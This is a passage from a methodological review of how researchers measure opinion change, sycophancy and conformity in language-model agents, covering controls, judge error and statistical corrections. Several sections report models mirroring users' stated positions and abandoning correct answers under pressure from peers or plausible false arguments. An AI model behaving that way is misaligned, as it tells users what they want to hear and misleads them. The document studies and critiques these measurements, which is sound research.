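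Subtracting these distances is a crude correction because they have no direction. An agent that moves 0.2 outwards when left alone and 0.2 inwards in a discussion moves the same distance in both conditions, although discussion made a difference of 0.4. Discussion could have had an effect like this on GPT-4.1 despite its figure of −0.03. Comparing each persona's final score in the two conditions would avoid the problem.

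Some of the movement in the control may also come from the starting scores, which the researchers appear to have assigned along with the personas. If a persona scores 0.5 on the questionnaire but its assigned score is 0.7, the agent appears to have moved by 0.2 before anything happens.

The differences between models are probably real, at least in broad terms. When groups discussed a four-day working week instead, the six models ranked in nearly the same order of final spread, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But each result comes from three to five runs. The control also removes writing as well as reading, so part of the effect could come from agents writing out their own case.

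### Separating a partner's influence from the model's habits

A control condition shows how much agents move by themselves, but not why. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, tried to divide the movement into its causes. They had pairs of agents exchange arguments for five rounds on twelve statements:

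- **Scientific consensus:** climate change is an important issue to address; vaccinations are necessary for public health; the earth is flat.
- **Social controversies:** the global distribution of wealth is fair; abortions should be legal; social media has a positive impact on society.
- **Philosophy:** artificial intelligence is dangerous; only believers in God can be moral; humans have free will.
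- **Taste:** Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky; pizza is better than sushi; modern art is more meaningful than classical art.

After each round, every agent rated the statement and its negation on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. The researchers kept these questions out of the agents' memory so that the measurement could not affect the conversation. They calculated each rating by averaging all five possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of taking a single answer. For example, a model that gives 1 a probability of 70% and 2 a probability of 30% gets a rating of 1.3.

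Their statistical model treats each change of opinion as the sum of four pulls plus random variation. The agent moves towards its partner's current opinion, towards the language model's default opinion on the topic, and towards "strongly agree", whatever the statement says. The agent that speaks second also moves towards the first speaker's opening opinion, an effect known as anchoring. Each pull is proportional to the distance between the agent's opinion and the one it is pulled towards, and fades as the discussion goes on. A pull with negative strength moves the agent away from that opinion.

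Negated statements can separate a model's default opinion from agreement bias. A model whose default opinion is that climate change matters should disagree with the claim that it doesn't, whereas agreement bias shifts answers towards "strongly agree" for both the original statement and its negation.

Brockers and colleagues estimated these average strengths:

| Model | Partner | Default opinion | Agreement | First speaker |
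|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.022 | −0.036 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.037 | 0.063 | −0.015 | −0.035 |
| Mixtral | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.019 | −0.015 |
| DolphinMixtral | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.010 | −0.002 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.0005 | −0.013 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.004 | 0.002 | −0.0008 | −0.007 |

The absolute values are hard to interpret. Taken literally, a strength of 0.03 would close 3% of the distance in the first round, but most agents had nearly settled by the end of that round. The numbers may be on a different scale from the formula, so they are better suited to comparisons.

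Even comparisons between the pulls need care, because they fade at different speeds and act over different distances. When the researchers fitted each pull alone, the default opinion explained the changes best in all six models, and the partner came second in most. Agreement bias mattered most in Llama, where it explained about as much as either of these, and hardly at all in GPT-4o mini and Grok. The pull of the first speaker predicted very little by itself, despite its large values in the table. The partner had relatively more influence in GPT-4o mini and Grok, whose opinions moved least overall, but mainly because the other pulls on these two models were so weak.

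This supports the pull towards a default opinion that other researchers inferred from embeddings, because the pull also appears here in direct ratings. Brockers and colleagues also tested it by deliberately changing the default. They trained five versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, each on messages with a different level of agreement, and the estimated defaults rose with the level of agreement. The version trained on strong disagreement was the only model with a default on the sceptical side.

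A model's estimated default can differ from the opinion it reports when asked. Without a persona, Llama rated the statement that humans have free will at 0.86, but its estimated default on that topic was −1.99. The four pulls overlap, and an error in the estimate of one can distort the estimate of another.

Negated statements also cause problems. Without a persona, Mixtral gave a rating of 1.00 both to the statement that humans have free will and to its negation, which clearly shows agreement bias. GPT-4o mini gave −1.00 to both versions of the statement about God and morality, but the negated version was "You cannot only be a moral person if you believe in God", and it isn't obvious what agreeing with that would mean. The reversed items in the subsidy study avoid this problem because they are separate claims, not sentences with "not" added.

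Some agents never took up their assigned positions. For example, Brockers and colleagues assigned Llama strong opposition to vaccination, but it produced a disclaimer about the scientific consensus. Its rating before the discussion was 1.994, almost the opposite of the assigned −2. Measuring change from the assigned position would have counted this refusal as one of the largest opinion changes in the study.

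The answer probabilities also help distinguish between neutral ratings. DolphinMixtral averaged −0.01 on whether abortions should be legal, with its probability spread almost evenly over the five answers. Mixtral averaged 0.00 on whether artificial intelligence is dangerous and put nearly all its probability on the middle answer. When an agent's probabilities were more widely spread, its rating tended to change by a less predictable amount in the next round, so two agents with the same neutral rating may differ in how stable their ratings are.

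### When "accept" counts as a change of opinion

Some simulations ask the agent whether it accepts an argument instead of asking for a rating. *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025, EPJ Data Science) had agents discuss the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship once all its planks have been replaced. One agent tries to persuade another, and if the listener says it accepts the argument, the simulation applies a rule that moves the listener's opinion one step.

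The rule cannot distinguish persuasion from agreeableness. An agent that says "accept" out of politeness gets the same new opinion as one convinced by an argument. On a five-point scale, four polite acceptances would move it from one end to the other. Brockers and colleagues note that agents in these Ship of Theseus simulations had a strong bias towards agreeing with the statement put to them, whether or not it was negated.

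The agents accepted some arguments and not others, as the title says, but this is weak evidence that their opinions changed, because an agent can be polite selectively, for instance towards opinions close to its own. It would be better to ask the listener to rate balanced items after each verdict. If the rating moved after only some of the acceptances, the other acceptances were probably courtesy.

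### Public posts and private ratings

*DEBATE* compares expressed and reported positions in people as well as in agents. It contains discussions among 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four, on 107 topics such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Each participant privately rated a statement on their topic from 1 to 6, then met the other three members one at a time. At each meeting, both wrote a short public post and chatted for four minutes. At the end, everyone privately rated the statement again. A model judge rated the posts on the same six-point scale.

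The researchers then replaced each participant with an agent that had the same demographic profile, initial rating and first post, and let the agents continue the discussion. They used three measures of error, each calculated separately for public and private positions:

- *Single-opinion error* is the average distance between the agent's position and that of the person it represents.
- *Update error* is the average distance between their changes. If the person moves from 5 to 4 and the agent from 5 to 2, the error is 2.
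- *Convergence error* compares how much the spread of positions changed in the human group and in the simulated one.

For Llama 3.1 8B, these errors were 1.59, 1.64 and 0.78 in public and 1.81, 1.73 and 0.80 in private. *DEBATE* reports that the errors for single opinions and updates are correlated across models. In private ratings, this correlation largely follows from the design, because the agent starts with the person's own rating. If both start at 5, the difference between their changes equals the difference between their final ratings.

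The next table shows the average change in spread within groups. More negative numbers mean more convergence. The columns come from two test samples.

| | 104 topics, public | 104 topics, private | 32 topics, public | 32 topics, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.085 | −0.096 | −0.113 | −0.081 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.179 | −0.345 | −0.101 | −0.468 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −0.326 | −0.579 | −0.458 | −0.673 |
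| Mistral 7B | −0.348 | −0.476 | −0.556 | −0.624 |

Simulated groups usually converge more than human ones both in public and in private, but the size of the difference depends on which is measured. In the sample of 32 topics, Llama's posts converged slightly less than people's, while its private ratings converged nearly six times as much. In the larger sample, Mistral converged most in public and Qwen most in private. A researcher's conclusion about either model could therefore depend on which measure they used.

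The overall finding doesn't depend on the judge. When people labelled the statements from 20 groups, the spread of positions in public posts fell by 0.12 among people and 0.24 among Llama agents. In private statements, it fell by 0.11 among people and 0.33 among Llama agents.

All three models converged more in private than in public in both samples. If the agents had merely been polite to each other while keeping their own opinions, the reverse would be more likely. But the private measure covers one more conversation than the public one, because agents write the third post before the last chat and give the final rating after it. Agents are also told to answer the final question "based on your previous discussions", which could encourage them to report a change.

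Other agents don't see an agent's private rating, but the rating still depends on what the prompt contains. Removing the initial rating and first post from the memory of GPT-4o mini agents roughly doubled convergence, from −0.28 to −0.57 in public and from −0.32 to −0.59 in private. Much of an agent's apparent firmness can come from being reminded of what it said before, as Qian also found.

### A debate between people and a model

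In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues compared how much people's and a model's opinions changed when they debated each other. They recruited 266 Americans, assigned each person one of 50 topics and had GPT-4o argue the opposite side. Some participants debated a standard chatbot for at least ten minutes, and others debated one that had been given their background and opinions. A control group read a static statement against their view.

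On a five-point scale, people's ratings changed by an average of 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one, regardless of direction. The model's ratings changed by 1.19 and 1.48 respectively. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely changed while the model's changed substantially.

People "barely shifted" only in comparison with the control group, whose ratings changed by 0.75. The model's change has no such baseline, because nobody measured its change in the control group and its score there is set to zero for every participant. Before the baseline is subtracted, the two changes are closer, at 0.87 for people and 1.19 for the model. The gap between person and model closed mainly because the person moved in 36 of the 166 debates, and mainly because the model moved in 89.

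The model's two scores also come from different sources. The prompt set its starting position at one end of the scale, and human readers confirmed that its opening arguments took the intended side. For its final position, the researchers gave the model the transcript and asked for a rating, a confidence level and a written argument. A model that starts at the end of the scale can move in only one direction. If GPT-4o tends to give moderate ratings when asked for its opinion, it would appear to have moved even after an unrelated conversation. Asking for the same rating straight after its opening argument would show how much of the shift existed before the participant replied.

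The conversations suggest that at least some of the shift was not an artefact. Participants who had debated the model saw its position move further towards theirs than the control group did. A GPT-4.1 classifier also found many turns in which the model moved towards the participant's position. In one example, a participant described how compulsory community service had led to a love of volunteering, and the model replied that the story showed how a requirement "can spark a passion". The model could make that concession and still oppose compulsory service.

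### Asking for an opinion and arguing about it

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) tests whether models take the same positions when a user asks for their opinion as when a user argues with them. The study covered 13 models and 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who talked to each model for five turns. In the direct condition, the user asked for the model's opinion with growing insistence. In the indirect condition, the user argued without ever asking for it. Both conditions were repeated with users who supported the claim under discussion, opposed it or were undecided. A model judge classified the final reply in each conversation.

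A model counts as mirroring if it endorses the claim to the supporter and rejects it to the opponent. The median model did so on 50% of topics when the user asked and on 79% when the user argued. That is an increase of about 1.6 times, although the abstract puts it at two to three times. Models differed greatly:

| Model | Mirroring, direct | Mirroring, indirect | Topics with a different classification |
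|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% | 74% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 78.9% | 89.5% | 24% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6% | 23.7% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% | 74% |

The last column, which shows how often the two conditions gave different results, is a poor guide to firmness. Mistral Large 3 has the lowest figure because it mirrored the user in both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely mirrored the user but shares the highest figure, partly because it often argued against the user in the indirect condition.

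Part of the increase in mirroring may come from the judge's instructions. In the indirect condition, Nogueira and colleagues told the judge to check whether the model conceded the user's arguments, pushed back or stayed balanced, since models rarely state explicit opinions when nobody asks for one. A model that grants a supporter's points and then an opponent's will count as having taken both sides, even though it may have conceded premises without changing its conclusion. Ending every indirect conversation by asking the model directly for its opinion would help to distinguish such concessions from changes of position.

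The direct condition isn't a neutral questionnaire either, because users who were supporters or opponents stated their view in the first turn. The 50% therefore already includes models that gave sycophantic answers.

### What a gap between the two positions can mean

An agent might praise its opponent's case against the car ban, agree with most of it and still rate its own support for the ban at 6 out of 7, as it did before. The agent may just be being polite. If so, telling it to write neutrally should narrow the gap between what it writes and its rating, without changing the rating. Qian's debates fit this pattern.

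Role-play can produce the same gap or the opposite one. An agent whose prompt makes it a shopkeeper may attack the ban in every message because a shopkeeper would. Its rating of its own opinion then depends on whether it answers as the shopkeeper or as the underlying model, and "What is your opinion?" can be read either way. The researcher can ask for both ratings. If the agent gives 2 as the shopkeeper and 6 as the model, it hasn't changed its mind between the debate and the questionnaire. It would be sensible to compare a rating of the messages with the 2, because comparing it with the 6 would mistake the end of a role for a change of opinion.

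The gap between the opinions agents report and the judge's ratings may also come from how each is measured. The judge may mistake caution for neutrality, or the questionnaire may cover reasons while the debate is about the conclusion. To check, a researcher can have agents state the position they just reported in one plain sentence, then have the judge rate those sentences. If agents that rate their support at 6 write sentences that the judge rates at 5, measurement alone can explain a one-point gap in the debate, without reference to the agents' manners or roles.

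## Answer changes in debate and what they say about persuadability

When an agent chooses answer B on a multiple-choice question and later chooses C, the change can be recorded without interpreting any messages, so tone and length can't distort the measurement. But the cause of the change may be unclear. Another agent may have convinced it, it may have followed the majority without being convinced, or it may have answered differently only because someone asked again.

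### Asking again with and without peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tried to separate these causes. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. The copies disagreed on 1,040 questions, which gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question. The researchers then asked the agent in each case to reconsider, under three separate conditions:

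- **Alone.** The agent saw only its own previous answer. It changed its answer in 37.0% of cases.
- **With peers' answers.** It also saw which answers the other four agents had chosen. It changed in 46.9% of cases.
- **With peers' reasoning.** It saw the other agents' answers and their explanations. It changed in 50.6% of cases.

A researcher who ran only the last condition would conclude that debate changed half of the answers, even though most of those changes would have happened without any debate.

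The next table compares the first two conditions case by case.

| | Changed with peers' answers | Kept its answer with peers' answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed alone | 1,342 | 581 | 1,923 |
| Kept its answer alone | 1,094 | 2,183 | 3,277 |
| Total | 2,436 | 2,764 | 5,200 |

Of the 2,436 answer changes that agents made after seeing their peers' answers, 1,342 (55%) came from agents that also changed their answer without seeing them. These changes can't simply be attributed to the peers, because being asked to reconsider was enough to produce a change. The peers may still have influenced which answer an agent switched to. For example, an agent might move from A to B alone, but from A to C when most of its peers chose C.

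Hao and colleagues use a stricter definition of conformity, in which the agent keeps its answer when alone but switches to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers. This happened in 960 of the 3,277 cases (29.3%) in which the agent kept its answer when alone.

### What a single repeat can show

The 29.3% figure relies on a single call to measure what an agent does alone. If an agent ignored its peers and had a 50% chance of switching between two answers on each call, in a quarter of cases it would keep its answer when alone and change it after seeing its peers' answers. If the new answer matched a peer's, the change would count as conformity under the definition.

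Requiring the new answer to match a peer's probably removes few such cases, because the peers are copies of the same model and their answers are the ones the agent is likely to drift to on its own. Of the 1,094 agents that changed only after seeing peers' answers, 88% moved to a peer's answer. The researchers could check how much of this reflects peer influence by counting how often agents that changed alone also landed on a peer's answer they had not seen.

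A more cautious estimate of the peers' influence is the number of agents that changed only with peers minus the number that changed only alone. If peers had no influence and the two conditions differed only by chance, these numbers would be about equal. In the table they are 1,094 and 581. The difference of 513 is 9.9% of all cases, the same as the difference between the two rates of change. This is good evidence of a net effect, and it doesn't require knowing which individual changes were random. The peers could have moved more agents than this, because some of the 581 may be agents that the peers persuaded to keep an answer they would otherwise have dropped.

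The label for changes due to reasoning has the same weakness. Hao and colleagues apply it to 487 cases in which the agent kept its answer in the first two conditions and switched to a peer's answer in the third. An unstable agent could also make that switch at random.

### How unstable agents are

Baseline instability also depends on how researchers measure it. Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, by asking each question three times in separate, identical calls. On average, 22.4% of the pairs of answers to a question disagreed, while 62 questions (31%) had at least one answer that differed.

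The researchers then showed the model its earlier answer and asked again. The model changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt was "Please answer this question again" and 16.7% when it was "Please reconsider this question". Seeing an earlier answer seems to keep a model consistent, as it did in Qian's debates, while a request to reconsider may suggest that something is wrong with the answer. A control therefore has to use the same wording as the experiment, as the three conditions on MMLU-Pro did.

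The 37% also comes only from questions on which five copies of one model had already disagreed, so it is not typical of the questions overall. On GPQA-Diamond, agents reconsidering alone changed 39.2% of their answers on the 105 questions that had caused disagreement, more than twice the rate for all 198 questions.

Turning down randomness does not remove the problem. The main experiments used a temperature of 0 (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words), and the five copies still disagreed on about a fifth of the MMLU-Pro questions. On GPQA-Diamond, raising the temperature to 1 increased the share of answers that changed alone from 39% to 47% but hardly affected strict conformity.

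Repeated sampling deals with random variation better than a single repeat. A researcher can ask an agent the same question ten times alone and ten times with its peers' answers, always from the same starting point. If the agent chooses B four times alone and seven times with peers who favour B, the estimated effect is 30 percentage points towards B. Ten calls are too few for a firm conclusion about one agent, but averaging over many questions makes the estimate more precise. This assumes that the calls are independent and that the two prompts differ only in the peers' answers.

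### Three models and two opposite rankings

Hao and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Pro experiment with two more models. The last two columns below show the same count of strict conformity, first as a share of the cases that were stable alone and then as a share of all cases.

| Model | Changed alone | Strict conformity, stable cases | Strict conformity, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.9% | 21.9% | 19.3% |
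| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 74.1% | 38.7% | 10.0% |

Qwen3-Plus is the most conformist model by one measure and the least by the other. It changed three quarters of its answers when asked to reconsider alone, so even a modest number of changes in debate makes up a large share of the answers that had been stable. Those answers are also the least reliably stable of any model's, because Qwen3-Plus might well have changed many of them if asked to reconsider a second time.

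Seeing peers' answers had opposite effects on GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus. Compared with reconsidering alone, it raised GPT-4o's rate of answer changes by 10 points, to 46.9%, and lowered Qwen3-Plus's by 26 points, to 47.8%. The raw rates alone would make the two models look equally persuadable. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers may have steadied Qwen3-Plus, a very unstable model.

The models also faced different questions, because each was tested on those on which its own copies disagreed: 1,040 for GPT-4o, 337 for Qwen3-Plus and 141 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A further experiment compared GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus more fairly, using 14,055 cases that both had answered correctly. Each model was shown three anonymous peers that supported the same wrong answer and one that supported the right one. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 4.1% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 1.4%. Both models kept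 their answers far more often than the earlier percentages suggest, probably because most of these questions were easier for them.

### What the peers wrote

Even when peers cause an agent to change its answer, their arguments may not have convinced it. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed likely to give in. They told each model that it had previously given the correct answer, then showed it one peer that supported a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

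| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text with no real argument | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The generic text only called the answer reasonable and consistent with the question. Compared with a bare claim, it made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer, made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to, and had little effect on Qwen3-Plus. A single persuadability score for each model would not show these differences. The false arguments were more persuasive than the generic text for all three models, but they were about 100 tokens longer, so their content may not explain the whole difference.

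GPT-4o's higher figures are not evidence that it is the most persuadable of the three. The researchers picked the cases for GPT-4o's weakness, and they described its previous answer correctly in only 253 of the 500. In 193 of the others, GPT-4o had originally given the answer the peer now supported, so "adopting" it could mean returning to its own view. Such returns probably don't explain most of the effect, because in a similar experiment on 500 cases GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 8.2% of the time without a peer and 63.6% with one.

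### Better, worse and merely different answers

A change of answer can be an improvement. Of the 960 cases of strict conformity, 349 went from wrong to correct, 295 from correct to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. An earlier version of the paper described 63.6% of these changes as going from correct to wrong. That is the share of the last two groups combined, so the earlier version seems to have counted moves between wrong answers as harm. Its figure implied that conformity mostly does damage, but in the corrected counts gains slightly outnumber losses.

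Debate also looks less useful when compared with reconsidering alone. Peers' reasoning raised the accuracy of individual agents on the disputed questions from 36.9% to 45.9%, but reconsidering alone raised it to 42.2%. When the five agents voted on all 4,900 questions, both methods reached 77.4% accuracy. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) similarly reports that, for three models on a set of hard MMLU questions, agents that corrected themselves in isolation did as well as or better than agents that debated.

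Multiple-choice answers don't show how far an agent moved. *Beyond Correctness*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that a model solves by filling in a coloured grid. Because grids can differ a little or a lot, the researchers could measure the distance from each answer to the correct one. If an agent replaces a grid that has twelve wrong squares with one that has three, this distance shrinks, but a right-or-wrong score stays the same, and a count of changed answers doesn't show that the new answer is better.

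Agents were more likely to revise answers that were further from the solution, and when they revised a wrong answer, the new one tended to be closer even if it was still wrong. Peers could also persuade agents to abandon correct answers, especially when the peers' own answers were nearly right. Distance from the solution is more informative than distance between two embeddings because the solution is a fixed reference point. Studies of opinion have no such point, but a rating scale at least puts the possible answers in order. The condition without peers is still needed, since an agent may also move closer to the solution by reconsidering alone.

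In the MMLU-Pro experiment, all the agents in a group were copies of one model, they saw their peers' answers only once, and every question had a correct answer. These limits also affect what the results can show about opinions. An agent may be more or less willing to give up a view about euthanasia than a calculation. The experiment's three conditions would also work for yes-or-no questions about policy, but the rates might differ.

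### How an imperfect score misranks models

Most debates don't end in multiple-choice answers, so a classifier or another automated score has to decide whether an agent's position changed. It can miss real changes and report false ones. If t is the true rate of change, d the share of real changes that the score detects, and f the share of unchanged positions that it wrongly reports as changed (the false-alarm rate), then

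observed rate = t × d + (1 − t) × f

Suppose a concise model and a wordy model each change position 10% of the time, and the score detects 80% of those changes. The false-alarm rate is 5% for the concise model but 25% for the wordy one, because longer, more varied text sometimes raises the score even when the model's position hasn't changed.

| | Real changes detected | False alarms | Observed rate |
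|---|---|---|---|
| Concise model | 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% | 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% | 12.5% |
| Wordy model | 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% | 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% | 30.5% |

The wordy model looks more than twice as persuadable as the concise one, but about three quarters of its recorded changes never happened. If the concise model truly changed its answer 20% of the time, twice as often as the wordy one, its observed rate would be only 20%, and it would still look less persuadable.

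*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the score overstates the rate when the true rate is below f / (f + 1 − d) and understates it when the true rate is above that threshold. The threshold is 20% for the concise model and 56% for the wordy model. Real changes of position are often rare, so overstatement is more likely.

A larger sample doesn't help, because the errors are systematic. With 100 pairs of statements, the margin of error around the wordy model's 30.5% is about 9 percentage points. With 10,000 pairs, the margin shrinks to less than 1 point, but the estimate is still 30.5%, which is wrong. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals also don't account for how much results vary with the prompt and the choice of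 judge, and that they miss the true value more often as the data grow.

Such reversals happen with real models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two model judges decide whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro correctly. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but it was 12.7 points lower in one judge's raw scores and 11.5 points lower in the other's. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The judges were grading answers, not detecting changes of opinion, but the same formula applies to any yes-or-no label.

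### One control for the agent and another for the score

An agent's instability and a score's errors are different problems. If an agent switches sides at random, a perfectly accurate score will show a change, and a careful human reader will see one too. The change is real, but nobody persuaded the agent. If the agent keeps its position and the score shows a change because the text became longer, asking the agent again will not reveal the mistake.

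A condition without influence, such as studies with rating scales have used, addresses the agent's instability. Subtracting its rate of change from the rate in the debate also removes false alarms, if they are equally common in both conditions. But some error remains. Suppose both models truly change 10% of the time in a debate and 4% of the time alone, so the debate adds 6 points. The observed difference is 6 × (d − f), which is 4.5 points for the concise model and 3.3 for the wordy one, so the wordy model now looks less persuadable even though the two are equal.

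False alarms may also be more common in the debate than in the control, since agents that answer each other may write more varied text than agents that restate a view alone. If the false-alarm rate is 5% in the control and 25% in the debate, the measure will show an effect of 20 percentage points even when no agent changes position. Comparing the two conditions won't reveal this error, but human readers can detect it if they label statements from both without knowing which is which.

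Scoring multiple-choice answers introduces almost no error, so the experiment by Hao and colleagues needs only the first kind of control, whereas a study that scores free text needs both kinds.

### Correcting the estimate with human labels

If the error rates are known, a researcher can solve the formula for the true rate:

t = (observed rate − f) / (d − f)

For the wordy model this gives (0.305 − 0.25) / 0.55, or 10%. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. To estimate d and f, people label a sample of the texts the judge labelled.

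The correction is accurate only if the error rates from that sample also hold for the texts being corrected. If a researcher measures them on the concise model and uses them for both, the wordy model's corrected rate is (0.305 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 34%, and the gap between two equally persuadable models grows from 18 points to 24. Fiedler found the same problem in the biology test. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen with one judge and 22 with the other, further from the truth than the raw scores. Each model therefore needs its own human-labelled sample.

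The correction also magnifies uncertainty, because it divides by d − f, which is small for a poor score. Lee and colleagues point out that once there is plenty of text for the judge to label, only the size of the human-labelled sample limits precision. If people label 200 random pairs of statements from the wordy model, the corrected estimate of 10% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, however many more pairs the judge labels. The human labels alone would give a margin of about 4 points.

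*Prediction-powered inference* avoids this loss by starting from the human labels:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (score's rate in all texts − score's rate in the sample)

Suppose people find changes in 9% of the 200 pairs, while the score gives 29% for the same pairs and 30.5% for all texts. The sample seems to contain slightly fewer changes than the full set, so with λ = 1 the estimate rises by 1.5 points to 10.5%. One version of the method, PPI++, sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the score is poor, λ is close to 0 and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. PPI++ would reduce the margin of error only from 4.2 to 3.9 points for the wordy model, but to about 3.0 points for the concise model, where the score is better.

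A correction can rank models correctly and still greatly overstate the gap between them, as PPI++ did in Fiedler's biology test. It was the only method that clearly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points, when it was actually 4.8.

*Design-based supervised learning* corrects individual labels, so that researchers can use them in a further analysis, such as a regression that compares several models. The researcher decides in advance how likely each text is to go to a human reader, and the corrected label is

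machine label + (human label − machine label) / probability of selection

for texts that people read, and the machine label alone for the rest. If readers see one pair in 50 and find that a recorded change (1) was no change (0), the corrected label is 1 − 50, or −49. The number makes no sense for that pair, but it stands in for the errors in the 49 or so pairs that nobody read, and the average comes out right over many random samples.

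The method works even if the machine labels are badly biased, and the researcher can send difficult texts to human readers more often than easy ones. But every text must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected, so the researcher can't just pick the debates that look interesting. All these methods also treat the human labels as correct, which is doubtful for vague or ironic statements. And they correct only the count of changes, so they can't show that a debate caused any of them.

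### How often label errors overturn conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much such errors affect research conclusions. They had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including stance detection, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour manifestos. The researchers counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels supported.

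Conclusions drawn from model labels were wrong about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none in 32% of cases and the opposite difference in 4%.

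Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. Baumann and colleagues treat a result as either significant or not, so a tiny change in the labels can turn a borderline result into a "wrong" one, and errors were most common near the significance threshold. The models are also old by now, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. But on one task, even labels with an F-score of 96 out of 100 led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. A few errors can create a false difference between two groups if most of them fall in one group, as they do with the wordy model.

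Human labels reduced false differences the most. With only 100 human labels and no machine labels, false differences appeared in about 10% of cases, compared with 30 to 38% when researchers added uncorrected machine labels. Correcting the machine labels with design-based supervised learning or a related method also reduced false differences, but it missed real ones up to 60 percentage points more often than leaving the labels uncorrected. A study that finds no difference in persuadability after such a correction may therefore have had too few human labels to detect one.

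Researchers can also get the result they want by trying several judges and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination that Baumann and colleagues tried produced a significant difference. They recommend that researchers choose the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to an analysis before the labelling model is released. In its test, six of the seven set-ups that had produced a false result with an earlier model did not do so with the next one. Committing this early makes it hard to choose a judge for the results it gives, but it offers no protection if the old and new judges both mistake longer text for a change of mind.
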